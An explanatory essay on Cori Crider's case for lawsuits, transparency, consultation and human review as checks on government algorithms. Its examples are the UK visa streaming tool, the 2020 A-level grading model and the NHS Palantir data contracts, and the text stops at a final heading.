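# Cori Crider's case for litigation and transparency as checks on government algorithms

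## What does Cori Crider argue about government algorithms?

Cori Crider, an American lawyer in London, argues that a government should use software to sort or judge people only if those people can find out about it, have a say in it and challenge it in court. She made most of this case in 2020 and 2021, in interviews, opinion pieces and statements about lawsuits, while she was a director of Foxglove, a non-profit that takes legal action over how governments and companies use technology. Her argument concerns automated decision systems, meaning software that makes a decision about a person or feeds into one. The term covers simple scoring rules as well as machine learning, because even crude software can do a lot of sorting. Martha Dark, who co-founded Foxglove with her, told Novara Media that the British government's visa-sorting tool was little more than a "fancy flowchart".

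Crider's first job after law school, in 2006, was representing prisoners at Guantánamo Bay for Reprieve, a human rights organisation. She spent twelve years there, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Cori Crider*. In 2019 she set up Foxglove with Dark and the solicitor Rosa Curling. She was a director for its first five years, according to Foxglove's *Cori Crider*, and has since moved to competition policy. Most of her examples come from three British disputes: the Home Office's visa tool, the statistical model that set A-level grades in 2020 (A-levels are the school-leaving exams that decide university places), and the National Health Service's contracts with the American data company Palantir.

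### From drone strikes to government offices

Crider traces her interest in the subject to American drone attacks. In *Killer algorithms*, a 2018 opinion piece in The Jordan Times, she describes interviewing survivors of a strike in Yemen about five years earlier, though a later interview dates this work to 2014. The dead included a village policeman and an imam who had preached against Al Qaeda days before. A surviving relative, the engineer Faisal bin Ali Jaber, asked her why the missiles had hit his family. She went with him to Washington, where White House officials met him but did not explain the strike.

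According to Crider, the United States had few human sources in Yemen and relied on bulk collection of phone and other signals data. Software flagged suspicious patterns in the data, and officials could then order a "signature strike", an attack on someone whose name they did not know. She said in Welcome to the Jungle's *This is how power is now exercised* (2020) that officials decided whether someone lived or died based on a SIM card and some data on how the phone was behaving.

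Crider states as fact that a signature strike killed bin Ali Jaber's relatives, but her evidence does not establish this. She relies on Washington's admission that it attacked people it could not identify, which shows that such strikes took place, but not that one caused these deaths. E-International Relations' *Death by Data*, which examines the same case, describes the attack only as "likely" a signature strike. The uncertainty still lends some support to her wider point, because the family had no way to resolve it.

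In 2025 she said on the podcast Computer Says Maybe that drone targeting was "the first automated decision system I ever met". It made her wonder where else officials were "treating people in a probabilistic or actuarial way", and she soon found examples in credit scores and prison risk scores. The 2018 piece ends with the questions she wanted people to ask about any data-driven policy: who is using the software, whom they are targeting, who gains and who loses, and how to hold both the users and the builders to account. She also presented the drone cases to technologists in the talk *When Data Kills* (2018).

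Someone harmed by a British ministry's visa software can, at least in principle, take the ministry to court. Bin Ali Jaber, whose case involved a missile, got a meeting but no answers. This difference matters a good deal for what Crider did next.

### Why sue over software?

Crider starts from the claim that automation makes political choices look technical. She told Novara Media around the start of December 2020 that the government was taking questions of politics and power and "trying to hide behind a curtain of technical neutrality". She compared Foxglove's cases to the end of *The Wizard of Oz*, when the curtain opens and the great machine turns out to be a man with a hand crank.

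The A-level model is a fair example. It gave heavy weight to each school's past results, so a strong pupil at a historically weak school could lose a grade for reasons unrelated to the pupil. One can defend this as a way to keep results in line with earlier years, but someone had to decide which pupils would be disadvantaged, and that decision can't be derived from statistics. Crider complained in a press release on 12 August 2020, reproduced in Statewatch's *UK* (2020), that the system "treats pupils as statistics, not individuals". She was objecting more to the priority given to consistency than to the arithmetic.

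None of this shows that software does worse than the officials it replaces. The Justice Gap's *Price and prejudice*, a 2020 article for which Crider gave an interview, reports that the Home Office was apparently already categorising nationalities before it automated the process. It also reports that the Department for Work and Pensions cleared a backlog of 30,000 pension claims within two weeks of introducing automation, and that a former official there could not see why anyone would be nostalgic for the old benefits system. Crider answers that efficiency is the wrong thing to maximise if doing so makes the system less fair. She also worries that if past refusals count as evidence of risk, each refusal makes the next one more likely, and an old prejudice produces evidence that seems to support it.

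Crider also objects to secrecy, because people cannot contest a system they do not know about, and in 2020 most people did not know about these systems. She told an interviewer that December that people can't be angry about what the authorities keep from them. The Justice Gap reported that at least 53 British local authorities were using algorithms for prediction. Researchers got that number through freedom of information requests, which are statutory requests for official records that a public body may refuse under listed exemptions. More than 100 of the requests had gone unanswered. The same article describes a Nigerian musician invited to play at Glastonbury and a Syrian game developer nominated for a prize in London. The Home Office refused both men visas, and neither knows for sure what part automation played.

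Crider uses litigation to obtain information about government algorithms. She told Novara Media that the government felt "perfectly able to ignore" freedom of information requests, whereas judicial review created "an affirmative duty to disclose evidence". In a judicial review, a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether its policy was wise. Before starting proceedings, the claimant's lawyers send a pre-action letter that sets out the proposed claim and gives the public body a chance to respond. Once a case is under way, the public body owes a duty of candour, which requires it to explain its decision fully and disclose the relevant facts.

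Litigation does not always force full disclosure. In March 2020, during its dispute over the visa tool, Foxglove reported that the Home Office was still refusing to disclose important details. A public body can also concede by dropping or changing what is under challenge before a court rules, often without admitting that it broke the law. In August 2020, the Home Office's lawyers agreed to suspend the visa tool but added that the home secretary did not accept the allegations, according to Trendall (2020) in *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*. A concession gives the claimant much of what they wanted, but it also ends the proceedings that were forcing the public body to release documents.

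Crider wants public confrontation as well as documents. She helped start Foxglove partly because she was irritated by digital ethics conferences, where executives and engineers dominated the stage and she found the talk "too consensus-driven". Her reaction at one of them was that "someone just needs to sue these people". A lawsuit forces a named opponent to give reasons, and the resulting row draws in people who would never attend a panel discussion.

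The least developed part of the argument is what the public then does with the information. After the government abandoned the A-level model, Crider said in Leigh Day's *Government announces u-turn over A-level grading* (2020) that ministers should in future be open about what they were prioritising and trading off, "and see whether citizens agree". A court can order disclosure, but it can't ask citizens whether they agree. The Justice Gap also points out that some systems are too complex for a lawyer or judge to follow, even with the paperwork.

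Crider's statement on the visa tool, which Computer Weekly carried, called for "democracy, not government by algorithm". A harder problem for her position is that people applying for visas from abroad generally have no vote in Britain, and a majority of those who do vote might be content with sorting by nationality. Public approval would not make that sorting fair or lawful. Her position seems to require courts to protect people whom the public might be happy to treat badly, while leaving the public to decide matters that no court can.

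### The four checks

Crider and Foxglove repeatedly asked for four checks on government algorithms, though she never published a formal programme. The evidence that she personally argued for these checks is stronger for some than for others.

Of Crider's arguments, the one for legal accountability is the best documented. "Judicial review protects everyone," she said on 17 August 2020, the day of the A-level reversal. It is meant to let one person stop an unlawful system, regardless of their political influence. Much of the law involved predates modern AI. For instance, the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have due regard to discrimination and equality in whatever they do. The student's lawyers in the A-level dispute also relied on the ordinary public law rule that a decision-maker must consider what is relevant and disregard what is not.

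Crider recalled in 2025 that she had almost never relied on human rights law in her national security cases, because it tended to lose. She admired advocates who won over conservative judges with Magna Carta and the common law. She also dismisses voluntary codes. "I like laws with cops," she used to tell colleagues who cited unenforceable principles for business.

There is less evidence that Crider argues for publishing impact assessments. Data protection law requires an organisation to write a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks to people, before any high-risk use of personal data. Publishing the assessment lets outsiders hold the organisation to it. The nearest statement under Crider's own name is in openDemocracy's *We’ve won our lawsuit over Matt Hancock’s £23m NHS data deal*, an opinion piece of 30 March 2021 that she wrote with Mary Fitzgerald, the site's editor-in-chief.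 They welcomed a government promise that there would be no more "mission creep without assessing our rights". This is a call for assessment, but it does not mention publication. Computer Weekly reported that openDemocracy, the claimant in the case, explicitly demanded that the government "complete and publish" an assessment. Foxglove's unsigned announcement, *Success! UK government concedes lawsuit over £23m NHS ‘data deal’*, mentions a new analysis of compliance with data protection law before any expansion, but not its publication.

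Crider has consistently argued for consultation before the government uses an algorithm. In August 2020, when the Home Office gave up the visa tool, she said that experts and the public should be asked "whether automation is appropriate at all" before any further system went live. Official consultations often skip that question, taking the system for granted and inviting comments on the details. In a later openDemocracy article, *Why Palantir’s latest NHS land-grab is such bad news for patients*, she added a practical reason for consultation, writing that the health service's past data schemes failed because the government had not taken the time to get governance or consent right.

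A regulator can consult the public and still use a model that people weren't consulted on. Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, may have done this in 2020. It consulted on grading, but the student's lawyers complained that the model it used was very different from the one it had announced after the consultation, according to Leigh Day's *Law firm threatening legal action over A-level grades* (2020).

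In human review, a person with the authority and information to change an automated result examines the case. Crider is mostly sceptical of it. In her 2020 Justice Gap interview, given before the visa tool's withdrawal, she asked readers to imagine a Home Office worker in Croydon with a mass of daily targets, handling the "green" queue of applications that the tool had marked low-risk. She said such a worker was not going to review each one sharply, so the colour of the queue was bound to affect the outcome. Psychologists call this tendency to defer to a machine's suggestions automation bias.

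The Croydon worker is a thought experiment. Figures on how often staff overrode the tool would be needed to show how strong the effect was. The point about targets has some support from a parliamentary group investigating visa refusals for African applicants, which found that pressure to meet targets damaged the quality and fairness of decisions. Crider raised the same worry about Yemen in the 2018 article, pointing out that a human being had fired the missiles but "almost certainly did so on the software's recommendation", so having a person in the loop had not helped.

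Crider asks for review that can change the result. On 16 August 2020 she called for A-level appeals on academic merit that considered teachers' grades and could move a pupil's mark up as well as down. Foxglove had demanded free appeals four days earlier, in the notes to its press release. The law may separately require something similar. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, explains that a lack of human oversight may amount to an unlawful "fettering of discretion", in which an official applies a fixed rule and stops considering the individual case, or to an unlawful handing over of the official's authority.

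### Controls before use

Crider is more guarded about transparency and litigation than her reputation might suggest. "I don't want to say I hate transparency," she told Novara Media, calling it the beginning of the conversation about justice, not the end. A ministry could disclose everything about an unfair system and keep using it. In the same interview, Dark said the longer-term question is whether these systems should be used at all, and on what terms.

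In the December 2020 interview, Crider said that Foxglove "absolutely" did not want to keep suing over government algorithms and would prefer controls that applied before governments started using the technology. Her models were Amsterdam and Helsinki, which both announced algorithm registers in September 2020. These public registers list the automated systems a city uses, explain how each one works and name the official responsible for it. "We need this for every public authority in the UK," she wrote on Twitter that month.

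With a register, the musician and the game developer could at least look up whether the Home Office used such a tool. Novara Media reported that Foxglove hoped registers would mean the public agreed to a technology in advance instead of scrutinising it afterwards. But a register only informs people, and getting their consent would still require someone to ask them and be prepared to accept a refusal.

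*Data in government*, from March 2020, is Foxglove's fullest early statement on regulation. It has no named author, so it shows the organisation's position but not necessarily Crider's wording. It responded to a February 2020 report on artificial intelligence in the public sector by the Committee on Standards in Public Life, an official body that advises on ethics in government. The committee had found that the government published no central record of where it used AI. Foxglove agreed, and argued that better regulation would make court cases like its own "more of a last resort". Foxglove thought it was too early to say whether existing equality and data protection law was strong enough.

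Foxglove disagreed with the committee's assumption that good governance could make any system acceptable. It replied that some technologies may be so prone to harm that no regulation can fix them. It gave facial recognition as its example and suggested a moratorium, with no rollout unless the public had explicitly consented. This goes further than the four checks, all of which rest on the assumption that a system could pass.

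### Campaigning through the courts

"Our objective is never about winning the case," Crider said in the December 2020 interview. "Our objective is to change society." She said Foxglove was trying to make bad behaviour have worse consequences for powerful institutions, rather than persuade them to do the right thing, and that it only needed to win often enough to change the political calculation.

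The quotation is very useful to critics of judicial review. They argue that courts exist to settle legal disputes, and that a group that sues to make a policy harder to pursue is using judges' time and public money to fight a political battle it might lose at an election. This objection had some practical force in 2020, when Crider and others feared that the government was already moving to limit judicial review through constitutional reform.

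The best reply is that a claimant's motive has no bearing on whether a ministry broke the law. Campaigners win only if they show that the government acted unlawfully, whatever else they hoped to achieve. Judges cannot strike down a policy for being unwise, so campaigners still have to win wider political change outside court. The clients also had their own grievances. The claimant against the Home Office was a charity that works on immigrants' welfare. The A-level challenge was brought in the name of Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old who had just left a London comprehensive and was acting for fellow students whose grades the model had lowered.

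But that reply depends on a judge deciding the case. If a government backs down early because of bad publicity, no court has tested the legal claim, and a weak case with good publicity might do as well as a strong one. Crider does not distinguish between these cases when she talks about raising costs.

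## What did the visa and A-level challenges achieve?

In August 2020 the government dropped the visa tool and the A-level model within two weeks of each other, before a judge had heard either case. The A-level students got new grades. The Home Office sorted visa applications without using nationality for about fifteen months, then brought it back.

### How the visa tool sorted people

In 2015 the Home Office introduced its "streaming tool", a decision tree (a fixed series of yes/no questions) that rated each application green (low risk), amber (medium) or red (high). The Home Office kept a list of nationalities it regarded as suspect, and anyone from a listed country automatically got a red rating, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). For everyone else, nationality could still raise the risk rating in combination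 with other factors. The Home Office never revealed how it weighted these factors.

The colour determined how long an officer spent on a case. The figures below are for visit visas handled in Croydon. They come from *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017), a report by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, an official watchdog. The application figures and grant rates cover January and February 2017.

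| Rating | Applications | Visas granted | Decisions expected per officer per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96.4% | 75 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81.1% | 35 |
| Red | 6,421 | 48.6% | 25 |

These targets left an officer about six minutes for a green application and eighteen for a red one. An officer who wanted to approve a red application also had to justify it to a more senior colleague. Managers did not have to check decisions that agreed with the colour, apart from routine quality checks, so refusing a red application was easier than approving it.

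Crider imagines a Croydon worker too busy to look hard at the green queue, and these numbers fit that picture fairly well. Officers refused fewer than 500 of the 13,560 green applications, but they also granted nearly half of the red ones. The table can't show how much the colours influenced officers, because an accurate tool would produce the same pattern even if officers ignored it. To find out, the Home Office would have had to give officers the same applications with and without the colours, and it doesn't appear to have tried this. Among applications to settle in Britain, Croydon granted 72% of the reds and only 62.5% of the ambers, which suggests that officers there were not just following the tool.

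Inspectors came to a similar view on a later visit, in a report quoted by EIN, an immigration law information service. They were confident that officers did not refuse red applications automatically, but less sure that green ones got individual attention. Croydon was by then granting 99.5% of green applications.

### The alleged feedback loop

The Equality Act generally forbids discrimination by nationality, but a minister can authorise closer scrutiny of listed nationalities. The Home Office (2015) announced such an authorisation and said it would choose the nationalities using statistics and intelligence. These statistics were a problem because they included visa refusals. An earlier version, the Home Office's *Equality (Transit Visa, Entry Clearance, Leave to Enter)* authorisation (2011), allowed a minister to list a nationality based on one month's figures. Refusals, other adverse decisions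 and breaches of immigration law had to exceed 150 in total, and 50 for every 1,000 people admitted.

This example uses invented numbers and the 2011 thresholds. Countries A and B each send 2,000 applications a month, and their applicants are equally honest. With ordinary checks, officers refuse 7% from each country, or 140 a month, which is just under the limit. Then a gang starts selling forged bank statements in country A, refusals there reach 200, and the minister puts A on the list. Police arrest the gang, and A's applicants are soon as honest as B's again. But officers now examine A's applications more closely and refuse 15%, or 300 a month, while B's refusals stay at 140. The closer checks that come with being on the list produce enough refusals to keep A on it.

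This can happen even if the officers make no mistakes. All 300 refusals might be correct, and country B might have had just as many if officers had checked its applications as closely.

Foxglove's victory statement, *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm*, says Foxglove "discovered" that the tool had a feedback loop. Foxglove had found rules that made a loop likely, which is a good reason to worry but does not show that one occurred. To show that, Foxglove would have needed refusal rates for each nationality before and after it was listed, and the Home Office kept even the list secret.

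### The claim and the concession

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI) brought the claim with Foxglove's support. JCWI argued that the tool directly discriminated by race, which in the Equality Act includes nationality, and that the feedback loop made the tool irrational, according to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020). Foxglove also argued that the Home Office had failed to carry out the required data protection impact assessment.

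The ministerial authorisation was the main obstacle to the visa challenge, since it expressly allowed scrutiny by nationality. Foxglove argued that it allowed only scrutiny, while the tool's colour ratings had started to affect the decisions themselves. The Home Office denied this, and Computer Weekly's *Immigrants’ rights campaigners take Home Office to court over visa algorithm* quotes a spokesperson saying the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Crider essentially replied, with her example of the Croydon worker, that a person who formally makes the decision may have no time to make it independently.

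The inspectors' evidence was weaker than some accounts suggest. According to UK Human Rights Blog, Foxglove cited a finding that the tool had become a "de facto decision-making tool". But a later chief inspector, David Neal (2023), wrote in *An inspection of visit visa operations* that the 2017 report had raised a concern that it might become one. A Home Office manager did, however, tell Neal's inspectors something that would have helped the claimants: "Under the old system, red was refuse and green was issue." The Croydon figures show that this was an exaggeration, at least for red, but it is hard to reconcile with the department's public defence.

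The Home Office conceded in a letter dated 3 August 2020. It agreed to stop using the tool from 7 August while it redesigned the process, and to leave nationality out in the meantime. It said it would consider the claimants' points about unconscious bias and nationality, and aimed to finish the redesign by 30 October. It also undertook to carry out and disclose equality and data protection impact assessments for any new system. It continued to deny that the tool was discriminatory.

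JCWI's legal policy director, Chai Patel, said the decision "effectively concedes the claim", according to EIN's *Home Office suspends use of digital streaming tool for visa applications*. He had a point in practical terms, since the tool was no longer being used. But JCWI had also asked the court to declare the tool unlawful, and it did not get that declaration.

The lawsuit seems to have caused the change. Senior managers told Neal's inspectors that the lawsuit had made them reconsider their approach. They also said the pandemic had made this a convenient time to withdraw the tool, because few people were applying to visit. The Digital Freedom Fund, which helped pay for the case, thinks press coverage probably contributed too.

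### Nationality comes back

Under the interim system, staff checked each application against four criteria: recent travel to Britain or Ireland or residence in Europe, a trip costing no more than a tenth of the applicant's income, two years in work for the applicant or their sponsor, and a planned stay of under a month. Applications that met at least three went to a junior officer as "non-complex", and the rest went to a more senior one. Nationality was not one of the criteria, though people from poorer countries would presumably find the cost test harder to pass.

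On 30 October 2021 the Home Office reintroduced a list of nationalities that officers could examine more rigorously, as Neal recounts. The following month it partly automated the system, using a Microsoft Access database that compared applications with "risk profiles". In the winter of 2022–23, inspectors found 41 profiles that sent applications to the complex queue. The profiles included 21 nationalities.

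Neal concluded that the Home Office had "designed out" the old tool's ethical problems. The new profiles do combine nationality with other facts, such as a particular employer, whereas under the old tool a listed nationality was enough for a red rating. But some were broad. One covered people of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visit visa, because about 6% of those who matched it had claimed asylum after getting a visa. The other 94% were also put in the slower queue for complex applications. Of the applications received on one day in November 2022, the Home Office resolved 92% of the non-complex ones within fifteen working days, but only 50% of the complex ones.

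The feedback loop has narrowed but may not have gone. The list now depends on asylum claims and refusals for deception, so an ordinary refusal no longer counts. Closer checks will still tend to find more deception among the people who get them. The checks do catch real fraud. In one week, officers in Croydon found 80 to 100 forgeries among applications the system had sent for extra checks.

Changing the software didn't control everything officers did. At one centre, staff had to refer first-time travellers from Africa to a senior caseworker, although the policy contained no such rule. Inspectors could not confirm that the practice had a legal basis.

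The Home Office is now open about using nationality to route visa applications. Its guidance for staff on visit visas, *Complexity Application Routing Solution* (2023), states that the routing "includes nationality-based differentiation" where data support it, and requires a minister's authorisation for direct discrimination. Junior officers can grant visas but not refuse them. In *Visas* (October 2024), a written parliamentary answer, the minister Seema Malhotra named this routing system as the current one and said that neither it nor its predecessor used AI. The Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution (family migration)* (2025) states that the equivalent for family visas does not differentiate by nationality. Under both sets of guidance, staff must still record the reason for a rating as "outcome of streaming tool".

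JCWI's challenge ended the automatic red rating and led the Home Office to take equality law more seriously. Inspectors found an equality assessment for every risk profile, although five cited Wikipedia for statistics. But no court had decided whether the old sorting was lawful, so the Home Office had no ruling to comply with when it started using nationality again. One manager called the new process "legally bulletproof", though only a court could confirm that.

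### How the A-level model worked

The government cancelled the 2020 exams in March and asked for calculated grades that followed a similar pattern to other years. Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each pupil would probably have achieved and a ranking of the pupils in each subject. It describes the method in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

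For a class of ordinary size, the model started with the grades that the school's earlier pupils had got in the subject. It then adjusted for prior attainment, meaning how well pupils had done in previous exams. If this year's class had a stronger record than earlier classes, the model predicted more high grades. In simplified form, the calculation for each grade was:

*predicted share = school's past share + (share expected from this year's pupils − share expected from past pupils)*

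Both expected shares came from the pupils' earlier exam results. The model then gave out the predicted grades to pupils in the order their teachers had ranked them.

Suppose a class has 20 pupils. These numbers are invented.

| Grade | School's past share | Adjustment | Predicted share | Grades available | Teachers' grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| A | 10% | +5 | 15% | 3 | 5 |
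| B | 30% | +5 | 35% | 7 | 8 |
| C | 40% | −5 | 35% | 7 | 5 |
| D | 20% | −5 | 15% | 3 | 1 |

The top three pupils get As, the next seven get Bs, and so on down the ranking. The best pupil loses the predicted A* because there isn't one to give. The pupil in fourth place drops from an A to a B because the school has only three As. In all, ten of the twenty get a lower grade than their teachers proposed, even though the model accounts for this class being stronger than usual.

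Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades where a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject, counting both the current entry and the past data. With five pupils or fewer, it used the teachers' grades alone, according to Monckton Chambers' *Challenge to Ofqual’s exam algorithm* (2020). Ofqual reasoned, soundly, that no statistical model can reliably predict results for very small groups. But teachers' grades tended to be generous, so pupils in small classes gained, and small classes are more common in private schools. Leigh Day, the law firm acting for Curtis Parfitt-Ford, said top grades rose by 4.7% at independent schools and by much less at state schools.

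Fraser Whieldon's *Legal action threat over A-level results fiasco* reports that the process lowered 39.1% of grades, most by one grade. That total includes the 3.3% of grades that fell by two and the 0.2% that fell by three. Lawyers and campaigners often described this as 40% of students, but it is a percentage of grades, and most students take several subjects.

### Ofqual's defence

Ofqual had a serious argument for adjusting teachers' grades. By its figures, using them unchanged would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Almost all the teachers it interviewed said they had predicted how a pupil would do on a good day. Some schools were more optimistic than others, so a pupil with a strict teacher would have lost out to an equally able pupil with a generous one.

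Ofqual's evidence that the model was accurate is less convincing. When Ofqual tested the model on 2019 results, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. By that measure, a B for a pupil who deserved an A counts as accurate, yet a pupil can lose a university place over a single grade.

The Department for Education said the model could not be biased because it did not distinguish between types of school. This is a poor argument, since a rule about class size can favour private schools without mentioning them. The evidence on social class is mixed. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) shows that the adjustments were similar overall, but larger for better-off students at A and A* and larger for poorer students at lower grades.

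### "Grade the student, not the school"

Leigh Day sent Ofqual the formal pre-action letter on 14 August, the day after results came out. Besides making the complaints about irrelevant factors and consultation described earlier, the firm argued that Ofqual had exceeded its statutory powers, discriminated unlawfully and broken data protection law, according to Cornerstone Barristers' *U-turn on A-level algorithm in wake of JR threats* (2020). Ofqual had a duty to produce grades that reliably indicate what a student knows, and the lawyers said a school's history cannot show that.

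They also called the treatment of small classes irrational. Their example was a student whose teachers predict As in both maths and further maths. The school's past results pull the maths grade down to a B because that class is large, but the A in further maths stands because that class is small.

On 16 August Crider said, "The government needs to grade the student, not the school." She asked that day for appeals on academic merit, which was her clearest call for human review. Such an appeal would have let the fourth-placed pupil in the invented class above ask someone to look at her work and decide whether it deserved an A, whatever the school's past results. Parfitt-Ford objected that the government's own offer, appeals based on mock exams, was no use to many students because the pandemic had disrupted their mocks.

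Crider was right about what the model did to individuals, but wrong that it awarded grades on "some made-up bell curve". The distribution came from the school's own record, which was what she objected to. Appeals would not have solved Ofqual's problem of uneven generosity unless the reviewers applied a common standard. With almost two in five grades lowered, reviewers might have had hundreds of thousands of cases to examine before universities filled their places.

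On 17 August ministers announced that every student would get the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's, so nobody had to re-examine individual cases. Because no grade could fall below the teachers', at least 13.9% of grades had to be A*s and at least 65% had to be Bs or better. Ofqual had designed the model to prevent this inflation.

### Who brought down the model?

When Crider stepped down as a director, Foxglove credited her with "taking down the A Level grading algorithm in seven days". Cornerstone Barristers, who were among her side's lawyers, said the government was less than 24 hours from facing a judicial review claim when it backed down.

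But much else happened that week. Scotland abandoned a similar system on 11 August, the day before Foxglove's first legal letter. After the results came out, students protested in the streets, the equality watchdog warned it might intervene, and the Good Law Project, another campaign group that brings public interest cases, announced a separate challenge over appeal rights. Parfitt-Ford's petition passed 225,000 signatures. An amended appeals policy was published on 15 August and withdrawn the same day.

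The legal threat probably added to the pressure, and it gave ministers a deadline. But there is no statement here like that of the Home Office managers who later said a lawsuit had changed their minds, and after Scotland's reversal the English government might well have given way without the legal threat. A Leigh Day solicitor also warned that the reversal might not restore places to students whom universities had already rejected.

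The dispute ended before court proceedings began, so no court decided whether Ofqual had exceeded its powers or whether the grades counted as solely automated decisions, which data protection law restricts.

### Did suing produce more information than asking?

Crider preferred judicial review to freedom of information requests, arguing that officials can ignore a request but must disclose evidence in court. The visa dispute partly supports her. In a letter to Foxglove, the Home Office admitted that nationality was one of the factors the tool used. But the tool first became publicly known when staff showed it to lawyers visiting the Sheffield visa centre, and the grant rates came from inspectors. The Home Office conceded without disclosing the list of nationalities.

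The A-level dispute gives Crider's case less support. On 12 August Foxglove complained that Ofqual had disclosed very little. A day later Ofqual published a long technical report alongside the results, though litigation hadn't forced it to. Leigh Day asked for documents about the withdrawn appeals policy, but the government reversed course the next day. Students would have needed the report a few months earlier to object to the model before it graded them.

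Claimants may not need to see the model itself. *Government Models, Decision-Making, and the Public Law Presumption of Disclosure*, an academic paper on access to models in judicial review, raises the question of whether seeing one helps them. JCWI never saw how the streaming tool weighted its factors, but the crucial fact for its discrimination claim was that nationality was one of them.

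## What did the NHS data cases show about impact assessments and consultation?

The National Health Service's Covid-19 datastore, set up in March 2020, pooled health records from across England so that officials could follow the spread of the virus and see which hospitals were short of beds or oxygen. Palantir supplied Foundry, the software that joined the data together. NHS England, which oversees the health service there, stated in its impact assessment that it would not use the data to make automated decisions about individuals. The disputes over the datastore were about what a public body must assess, and whom it must consult, before it starts using people's data.

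### The 2020 contracts

The government announced the datastore on 28 March 2020, and on 3 April Foxglove filed freedom of information requests for the agreements with the companies involved. According to the timeline in Foxglove's *BREAKTHROUGH*, the government missed the statutory deadline and said on 14 May that it was still weighing transparency against the companies' commercial interests. By then Foxglove and the news site openDemocracy had sent a pre-action letter. On 5 June, hours before openDemocracy planned to go to court, the government released its contracts with Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Palantir and the London AI company Faculty.

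Palantir was charging £1, while Faculty was getting more than £1 million. openDemocracy's *Under pressure, UK government releases NHS COVID data deals with big tech* reports that the original terms let companies including Faculty and Palantir keep the intellectual property they created during the work, train their models on NHS data and profit from the results. A company could have used patients' records to improve a product and then sold it elsewhere.

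Government lawyers said a later amendment had fixed the problem in Faculty's contract, but they did not release the amendment. It came after Foxglove's first information request, which may have prompted it, though the government could have been renegotiating anyway. The episode is good evidence for Crider's view that officials respond to lawsuits more readily than to requests. The government released the contracts after about four weeks of threats to sue, having released nothing during the previous five weeks of requests.

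### What an impact assessment must contain

Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which Britain kept after leaving the European Union, requires organisations to complete an impact assessment before any high-risk use of personal data. It lists large-scale use of health data as an example. The assessment must describe the processing and its purpose, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to people and how the organisation will reduce them. The organisation must seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate", and review the assessment if the risks change. Article 35 does not require the organisation to publish the assessment.

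NHS England published its datastore assessment on the same day as the contracts. A later version, *Data Protection Impact Assessment NHS COVID-19 Data Store* (2022), gives the project's start date as 15 March 2020. The data protection officer signed the assessment in April. The senior doctor responsible for patient confidentiality signed on 11 May, after a review done "retrospectively due to urgency". The official responsible for information risk approved it on 25 November 2021, though that approval was probably for an update.

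NHS England also decided not to ask patients for their views, because the work had to start very quickly. That was a reasonable justification in March 2020, but a much weaker one by December, when the NHS signed a two-year contract.

The published version leaves out the whole risk section on security grounds, which removes much of what an outsider would want to check. But a careful reader can still notice that NHS England wrote in one place that the project would use a new platform and in another that it would not use a new system. A "yes" on the new system would have required a security policy and a risk assessment by the IT department, and the space for that assessment is blank. This may be a clerical error, but nobody outside could have raised it if NHS England had not published the document.

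In February 2021, Crider argued for openness about the datastore, saying that "needless secrecy" risked destroying trust in the health service among the communities where the government was trying to rebuild it (Hencke, 2021, *‘Benefiting NHS Patients or Big Tech?’*). She asked how ministers could plead with ethnic minority citizens and migrants to get vaccinated while giving a "spytech firm" a long-term role.

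### The £23 million contract

During the 2020 dispute, the government assured the campaigners that it would close the datastore after the pandemic and put any extension out to public tender, according to openDemocracy's *Controversial ‘spy tech’ firm Palantir lands £23m NHS data deal*. That December it gave Palantir a two-year contract worth up to £23 million. It used a purchasing framework that does not require a published tender, according to Digital Health's *Palantir awarded £23m deal to continue work on NHS Covid-19 Data Store* (2020). The contract also allowed work beyond Covid, including Brexit and NHS workforce plans.

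In February 2021 openDemocracy, with Foxglove's support, applied for judicial review. It argued that the government had a legal duty to consult the public before making such a large deal, and that the new contract needed its own impact assessment. *NHS faces legal action over Palantir contract* (Anderson, 2021) reports the NHS's reply that it had completed an assessment in April 2020 and would publish an update. The two sides disagreed over whether an assessment of an emergency project could cover a longer contract with wider purposes, though some of the campaigners' publicity gave the impression that no assessment existed.

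The claimants' case seems stronger on the assessment than on consultation. Adding Brexit and workforce planning to the uses of a pandemic database ought to prompt a review, and the Court of Appeal had shown the previous August, in the Bridges facial recognition case, that judges would reject an inadequate assessment. But consultation is required only "where appropriate", which gives an organisation some freedom to decide that it need not consult.

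In March 2021 the government made commitments and openDemocracy withdrew the claim. The most precise account of the terms is in Foxglove's announcement:

- The government would not let Palantir start using the datastore for non-Covid purposes without first consulting the public.
- Before any such expansion, it would carry out a new analysis of whether the expansion complied with data protection law.
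- It would engage the public, including through patient juries, on whether a company like Palantir was suitable for a long-term role in the NHS. (A patient jury is a panel of members of the public who hear evidence and give their view.)

Others described the terms differently. Crider and Mary Fitzgerald wrote in openDemocracy that the government had promised not to extend Palantir's *contract* beyond Covid without consultation. Byline Times' *Government Admits Defeat Over £23 Million NHS Data Contract* (2021) reported a promise not to expand the work without "notifying" the public, which is much weaker. BBC's *Palantir* reported that the NHS confirmed it would do another impact assessment if it extended the contract, but denied having paused anything. The government could argue that the promise did not cover a new platform bought under a new contract, whichever version is right.

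The two sides also disagreed about who had won. An NHS spokesperson said openDemocracy had dropped a "completely spurious claim" because it had no chance of succeeding. Martha Dark replied that the government had spent months insisting it did not have to consult and had never mentioned any plan to do so, according to Computer Weekly's *Privacy campaigners hail legal victory over Hancock and Palantir*. She invited the NHS to publish the legal correspondence. If her description of the correspondence is accurate, the lawsuit changed the government's position, even though openDemocracy had not won a case.

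### What happens when patients opt out

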